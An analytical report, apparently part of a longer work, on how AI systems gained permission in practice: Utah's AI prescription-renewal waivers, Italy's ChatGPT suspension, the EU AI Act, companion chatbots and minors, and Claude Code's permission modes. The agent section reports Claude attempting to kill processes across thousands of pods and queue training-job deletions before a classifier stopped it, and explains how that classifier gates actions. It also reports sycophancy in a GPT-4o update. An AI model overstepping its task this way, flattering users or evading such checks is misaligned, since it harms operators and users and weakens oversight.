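An early standard can also persist after better evidence becomes possible. In November 2018 the FDA acknowledged that nearly a fifth of current clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) shows that IDx-DR's maker tested the 2022 version on images from the original trial and got almost the same accuracy. Reusing the images is a sensible way to check that an update has not broken anything, and is much cheaper than recruiting another 900 people. But it cannot show whether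 the software works less well on patients or in clinics unlike those in the first trial.

### Utah waives its prescribing rules

The FDA regulates medical devices, while states license the people who practice medicine. Utah, like other states, let only licensed professionals authorize prescriptions. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The *Utah Code* lets the office sign agreements that allow a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere". The agency that regulates the field must also sign. Such an agreement is a waiver in the sense used earlier.

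Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, asked for one so that its AI could renew prescriptions. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is labeled a draft, but all parties had signed it by October 24, 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the program on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

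The contract lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including statins, blood pressure tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants, blood thinners, vitamins and melatonin. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

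A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

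The contract would reduce doctors' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal by itself and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Reviewing 250 cases can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones.

The state later made the first phase stricter. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the contract, the total rose from 250 to 2,250. Counting each group separately closes a gap, since 250 successful statin renewals would be little evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners.

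### Who is liable

The waiver protects Doctronic from state enforcement for unlicensed practice, but an injured patient can still sue the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the two state agencies that signed. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself.

The named doctor's position is less clear. The state says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But in the 2025 contract, it promised not to discipline a doctor under several rules on unprofessional conduct if the doctor relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber. A patient could still sue that doctor.

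TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, lists Mello among the state's advisers and mentions later changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability".

### What the first months showed

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

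Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of cases.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 66 of them, and about two would satisfy neither doctor. In the second phase, those two would go to the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. The AI would turn away the other 28 requests, and doctors would consider about nine of those refusals too cautious.

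The 97% agreement rate is skewed in the AI's favor. Only disagreements went to a second doctor, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests, which would make the existing figures a weaker guide to the system patients use.

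Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Utah had permitted autonomous prescribing, but a doctor was approving every prescription renewal. The agreement ran until October 2026, and the office treats any extension as a new decision.

### The doctors' objections

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

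The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory. The board has since gained some influence through a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself prove that the AI is safe to use alone. A pharmacist complained in Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on its list.

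Months before these objections, Doctronic had argued in the proposal attached to its contract that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a similar comparison when it considered whether the AI should need access to patients' health records, weighing the advantages of access against the information that American prescribers routinely have. The comparison counts against the board's letter, which describes a careful reassessment that many patients don't get.

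The access argument also has some merit. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. But he included patients who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals will not help them pay for it.

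Patients can already apply at any hour, in several languages and without an appointment, while a doctor still approves each request. Removing the doctor would mainly save waiting time and the cost of the review. These savings may be large if millions of people use the service, but the state has not yet measured them. The shortage of doctors does not by itself show that the review is unnecessary.

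The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah shows how states should regulate AI in healthcare* (2026) defends the pilot as a way to find out which steps in renewing a prescription protect patients and which only cause delay. The first phase suits this purpose well because it records what the AI would have done and what the doctor thought of it. Suspending the pilot in April would have stopped it from collecting that evidence while the risk was still low.

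### The first waiver as a template

Utah's waiver is not a legal predicate, and the state stresses that each agreement covers one company and one product, but in practice officials have reused it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a second company, Legion Health, got an agreement to renew psychiatric medicines that uses the same steps of 250 and 1,000 but requires agreement rates of 98% and 99%. Doctronic's contract listed the rates to measure but set no minimum. Its early results, even at 97%, would have fallen short of Legion's required rates.

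In autumn 2026, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself, with a daily review afterwards. Later, doctors check only a weekly sample.

The AI's task has therefore grown from renewing doctors' prescriptions to making the initial prescribing decision, while the opening phase has shrunk from 250 patients to 100. This looks like predicate drift, but Nolla may prescribe only creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, and the state requires two doctors to review each early prescription. It also requires at least 95% agreement before the AI can prescribe alone. A serious adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns every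 prescription to a doctor's review, an automatic rollback that Doctronic's original contract lacked.

Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah approved two other pilots at the same time, and that all three could eventually run without human review of each decision. In slides for the medical board, the state mentioned about 40 more proposals and suggested that an AI might one day hold a physician's license after a "digital residency".

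Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. None of this proves that Utah caused these states to act, since Texas and Wyoming have their own waiver programs.

### The FDA's silence

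A state cannot waive federal law, and Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), carried by ABC News. In comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed review before the pilot began.

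Doctronic had permission under state law before its system was used, but it may be operating while nobody has decided whether a federal rule applies, as Google was when it first put self-driving cars on California's roads.

The difference in evidence is large. IDx-DR, which answers one question about one disease, was tested in a trial with 900 patients and an independent reference standard. Doctronic's proposal relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Those visits were for new complaints, whereas the pilot concerns long-term medication. If the FDA later decides that such systems are devices, it will have to either ask for trials of services that patients already use or accept the pilots' data. Pavelle describes repeat use of Doctronic as "off the charts", so asking for trials is likely to become harder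 with time.

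## Consumer chatbots: mass use before specific rules, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI needed no permission to release ChatGPT, which would discuss statins with anyone who asked, whereas Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah before its chatbot could renew a statin prescription.

ChatGPT has little autonomy compared with a driverless car, because it writes an answer and the user decides what to do with it. (Chatbots that carry out tasks for the user came later.) But nobody at OpenAI approves an answer before the user reads it, and no regulator had examined what the program might tell a child or a person in distress.

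### A release that needed no permission

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, no American agency required a license for software that produces text. The FDA can regulate products intended for diagnosis or treatment, but OpenAI offered ChatGPT for general conversation.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covered the personal data in ChatGPT's training material and in users' messages, but it did not generally require a regulator's approval before launch. A company chooses its own legal justification for using the data, assesses the risks itself and must be able to defend both. American carmakers similarly certify their own cars.

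OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a research preview and made it free in order to collect feedback. It acknowledged that the model sometimes gave false answers and would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". According to an account of the launch quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days.

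### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment: it releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. It had been more cautious in 2019, when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. In June 2020 it began giving outside developers access to its models, and it later reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

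In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It added that society needs time to adjust, and that people who have tried a technology can contribute more to decisions about it. Kang similarly argues that early use of Uber let the public judge old taxi rules from experience.

The argument depends on each model being only somewhat more capable than the last, so that experience with one is good preparation for the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected a sudden leap but now expects steady progress, in which case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that precautions can stop working from one model to the next. He adds that a developer who waits for visible effects while capabilities grow exponentially will respond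 too late.

Iterative deployment exposes some problems more easily than others. A trick for extracting forbidden instructions may appear in the company's logs within hours, but emotional dependence can take months to develop, and a dependent user may rate the conversations highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter users too much. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The quick withdrawal supports OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, but the cause of the flattery shows that user feedback can mislead a developer.

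OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it released systems to "a steadily broadening group of people", but ChatGPT's launch was not a staged expansion in the sense used earlier. Within five days it had ten times as many users as the highest staff guess, and OpenAI did not have to pass any outside test before admitting more.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, intervened four months after the launch. On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details, affecting up to 440 Italians.

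The Garante's emergency order of March 30 addressed much more than the bug. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority was concerned that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people, and that OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but did not check users' ages.

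The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Il Foglio (2023) noted that this in effect made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI blocked Italian users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Uber, by contrast, had kept its cars running in San Francisco for a week after California told it to stop.

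On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. The main ones were:

| The Garante's condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data for training, before people sign up | Published a new privacy policy and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data, even if they have never used ChatGPT | Gave Europeans an online form |
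| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| Stop relying on a contract with users as the legal basis for training | Relied on "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| Add an age gate that keeps out minors | Refused children under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
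| Introduce age verification by September 30, 2023 | Said on September 29 that it had chosen an outside company to do this |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after OpenAI blocked it there. OpenAI applied many of the changes it had made for Italy across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. One national order therefore set a practical precedent for the continent.

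This was ratification with conditions, as described earlier, but it was provisional because the investigation continued. The conditions gave people more information and some control over their data. They did not require anyone to check ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI could keep training on personal data without asking for consent. The age gate relied on users to give their real age.

### The fine and the court

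On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide revenue for 2023. The fine included €9 million for failings in transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training, €320,000 for not reporting the March bug to the Garante, and €5.68 million for the inadequate information campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

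OpenAI argued that it was a research organization that had not planned a major consumer service, and that it improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT grew. The Garante replied that data protection law applies before a company starts using personal data, whether or not the product succeeds. It saw evidence of negligence in OpenAI's addressing the law only after ChatGPT had succeeded. OpenAI's risk assessment supports the Garante on timing, since the first draft was dated February 24, 2023, almost three months after launch.

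The defense describes a real difficulty with research previews, since a company may sincerely expect a small test and get a mass service. But the company can plan for this by limiting the number of accounts until it has done the necessary legal work.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole order, including the campaign, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

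The case depended on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a single base in the European Economic Area answers mainly to the regulator there. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognized it as the company's European base on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal case.

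The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the change, but the court held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead regulator, even if the violations are in the past. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, and that the Irish regulator can still take up the alleged violations.

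The article *Establish, Then Escape?* criticizes the court's reasoning and warns of an enforcement gap for the launch period. A company could launch without a European base, gain users and then move any pending case by opening an office. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* notes that OpenAI created its Irish company four days after the bug, but the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

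In Collingridge's terms, control was easier early than late. The emergency order changed the product within a month, whereas the fine took 19 months to impose and was then annulled by a court. The judgment concerned only the 2024 order, and the court noted that national regulators can still take urgent temporary measures.

### Could a country still ban ChatGPT?

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users at its 2023 developer conference. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million, according to *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its "collective" total at 1.2 billion.

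A ban would not be technically difficult, since OpenAI itself blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had recently become popular. Determined users can get around a block, but a company that wants to sell subscriptions and sign business contracts in a country has good reason to obey its regulators.

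Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that the output of Italian software developers fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT and then recovered. They also found increased use of tools for evading blocks. In March 2023 ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, about 3% of the population. If Italian use had grown twelvefold since then, as OpenAI's worldwide total did between 2023 and 2026, a ban would now affect more than 21 million people.

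OpenAI has itself found it hard to withdraw a product that people were used to. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but many users complained that they missed the old one's personality, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI then waited until few people were still choosing GPT-4o before removing it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Italy's case shows that a regulator could suspend ChatGPT when 3% of the population used it, but no regulator has tried a comparable suspension at today's scale. A permanent national ban on general chatbots now seems politically unrealistic in most democracies, but a short suspension over a specific fault, with clear conditions for lifting it, is still plausible.

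### How the release changed the EU AI Act

While the Garante was applying an existing law, the European Union was negotiating a new one. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated systems mainly by their intended purpose. It prohibited a few uses and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. For ordinary chatbots, it required little more than telling people they were talking to a machine.

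ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because it has no single purpose. A recruiter can ask it to rank applicants even if OpenAI never sold it for that. The draft assumed that a maker would know what its product was for, so this is policy disruption as Biber and colleagues describe it.

EU member states had already addressed general-purpose AI in a draft in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They adopted a common position with duties for such systems on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so the launch can hardly have shaped that text. ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which added separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which many products are built, and for generative AI in particular. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, but the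 final deal in December kept binding duties.

Under the act as adopted in 2024, the maker of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. That puts GPT-4, the leading product of the time, just above the threshold, which suggests that the drafters had it in mind.

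Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The main dates for chatbots and the models behind them are:

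| Duty or power | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Power of the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
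| Duties for high-risk uses | 2027 and 2028 |

The duties for models began two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement began a year later. The temporary exemption for older models is good evidence that existing deployments influenced the timetable.

The act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. However, the amendments clarify the AI Office's role in supervising products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. These products include ChatGPT, so OpenAI will find it harder to dispute which authority is in charge than it did under the GDPR.

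### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character and keeps up the relationship over many conversations. Character.AI, one of the best known, opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Its users chat with characters that they or other people have created.

In February 2023, eight weeks before its ChatGPT order, the Garante restricted Replika, another companion chatbot, partly because of risks to children. It fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025.

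In the United States, bereaved parents applied the first pressure. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of the danger. Two Texas families filed another suit that December.

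The defendants argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. She declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas it expressed.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and one trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. The case therefore set a weak formal precedent, but the ruling showed other families and their lawyers that such a case could survive an early challenge.

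General assistants can become companions too. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility, but that September it introduced parental controls that let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

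Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it promised better age checks. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

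This rolled back part of the operating domain, much like Waymo's loss of the freeways, except that the company imposed the restriction on itself. It gave up relatively little, because Character.AI said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. No law yet required the restriction, so the company could restore the feature if the pressure eased. The restriction's effectiveness also depends on how well the age checks work.

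California had enacted its own law, SB 243, two weeks earlier, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

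The duties toward minors depend on what the company knows, which gives it a reason not to look closely at a user's age. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. California thus allowed companies to offer such companions to minors, a practice Character.AI ended a few weeks later.

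The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested these products for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. Such a study imposes no new duties, but it can lead to enforcement.

### The assistant and the companion

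European regulators have largely accepted the general assistant, with conditions. The AI Act regulates how companies make and monitor general-purpose models, on the assumption that these models will stay on the market. It does not settle whether OpenAI's original data collection was lawful. In the United States, no federal rule has formally accepted the general assistant. Over a billion people may treat it as normal, which sets a practical precedent but gives OpenAI no legal defense.

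Companion chatbots are less firmly accepted. California allowed them with conditions for both adults and children. Italy restricted one product, and Character.AI withdrew its main feature from minors. These decisions are consistent with broad acceptance of companions for adults, but do not show that unsupervised use by children is accepted.

One chatbot can be both a general assistant and a companion. SB 243 defines a companion partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and a teenager may use ChatGPT that way even if OpenAI built it to help with homework. A rule that depends on the product's label would not cover the use that worried Adam Raine's parents. Regulators could instead set duties based on how a chatbot behaves, such as how it responds to a user in crisis, whatever the company calls it.

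### Did existing law apply all along?

Defenders of the early releases can reply that chatbots were always subject to existing law. Il Foglio wrote in April 2023 that Europe already regulated AI through data protection law. The FTC could always pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and Garcia's lawyers relied on product liability law that is much older than chatbots. Thierer would see these cases as the ordinary legal correction he recommended in place of advance permission.

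The reply is right about the companies' duties, but if existing law applied from the first day, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT may have been unlawful from that day. Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land.

Existing law was also a slow and uncertain safeguard. Italy's order worked quickly because one official could stop the service before the investigation ended. Most American consumer and product law has no equivalent power that regulators routinely use against software, so a family usually has to sue after the harm. Garcia filed her case nearly eight months after her son died, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors a year after that. An age check and a tested response to suicidal users would have been reasonable requirements for a companion chatbot in 2022, and regulators did not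 need to understand large language models to ask for them.

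## AI agents: permissions widened by users, vendors and courts, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot can recommend running shoes for a user to buy, but an AI agent can open the shop's website, pick a size and pay. This may take dozens of steps, and somebody has to decide which ones the agent may take without asking.

As with ChatGPT, companies needed no permit to release AI agents. In October 2024 Anthropic let outside programmers try a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. In February 2025 it released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Since then users have given agents more freedom, Anthropic has made some of that freedom the default, and an American appeals court has lifted an order barring a shopping agent from Amazon's store.

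### From a prompt for each action to an automated check

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. To use a tool, the model produces a request, such as a command to run, and the program around it either carries out the request or blocks it. An agent's permissions are the settings that determine which requests the program carries out.

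Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, which involves editing two files, installing a package and deleting a folder. Until August 2026, the program by default stopped before each action and showed a permission prompt, where the programmer could approve or reject the action.

Programmers could also reduce the number of prompts. An allow-rule lets the agent run every command of a certain type without a prompt. A rule for one harmless command adds little risk, but a rule for Python scripts lets the agent do nearly anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger. A bypass mode turns off the prompts altogether.

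Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, a separate automated check on each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to manual prompts. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

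The danger exists even without a malicious user. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on shared servers). It also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier caught the commands before they ran.

Permission prompts keep a human in the loop by asking the user to approve actions. In auto mode the human is at most on the loop, since the user can still interrupt the agent but may not be watching it. This moves the user from approver towards observer on the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed.

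In late 2025, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, described default permissions based mainly on location. Codex could edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but needed approval to work outside the folder or use the network. It therefore gave users more autonomy by default than Claude Code did at the time, but within a smaller operating domain. By July 2026, Codex also had an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Claude Code's auto mode depends less on location, because its classifier can approve a command that reaches beyond the folder, such as sending code to the team's private repository. A fixed boundary is easier to understand and test than a classifier's judgment, but an agent confined to a folder can still damage or delete any of the files in it.

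### What experienced users do

The best public evidence on how people use these settings is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

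Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption figures only weakly support it. A user who is asked to approve every action can reject a bad one at that point, and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as the study acknowledges. The figures are also averages over all users with similar experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who auto-approve.

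Survivorship bias may also explain part of the rise in auto-approval. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. A user whose agent wrecked a project in the second week may have cancelled before reaching the experienced group.

In the study, Anthropic claimed that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang", and supported this with two measurements. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were coming to trust existing models more. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions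 per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Both measurements are consistent with an overhang, but they don't show how much more autonomy would be safe. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, perhaps because most requests were small. Anthropic's employees helped build the product and should be unusually good at noticing when it goes wrong. The study also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That rate doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised on something that is hard to undo. Anthropic warns that METR's figure and its own are not directly comparable. The company also earns money when people use its agents more.

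In a sample of 998,481 API tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably lower. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, which is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

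Anthropic ended the study by advising governments not to require human approval of every action, which it thought would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

### A new default for Claude Code

Six months later Anthropic acted on the same view. On August 7, 2026 it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had to turn auto mode on, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. On October 22 it said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

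Many users had already abandoned the old default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands, and nearly all of them had at least one rule that allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As in earlier cases, a practice had spread and the authority over the setting then ratified it with conditions, but here that authority was the vendor.

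The conditions made auto mode stricter than some users' existing setups. While it is on, auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules so that commands cannot skip the classifier. It would also reduce autonomy in the quarter of sessions that had no checks. But Anthropic kept the existing setting for anyone who had chosen a different default, though it might invite them once to switch. The change therefore mainly affected people who had never touched the setting.

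Those people matter because defaults shape habits. In February, Anthropic had noted that manual approval by default made new users more likely to supervise each action. By the same reasoning, the new default will make them more likely to leave the agent to work.

Turning auto mode off is technically easy. A user can change mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organization. Organizations may still come to depend on it. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses it for research agents that work overnight, and if the prompts returned, those agents would have to wait until someone was awake to respond. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

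### Does the classifier do better than the people it replaced?

Anthropic mainly argues that permission prompts had stopped working, since users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users are much more critical of plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. They seem more willing to exercise judgment on a question that matters than on yet another prompt after dozens in one afternoon.

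To measure how much the prompts protected anyone, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

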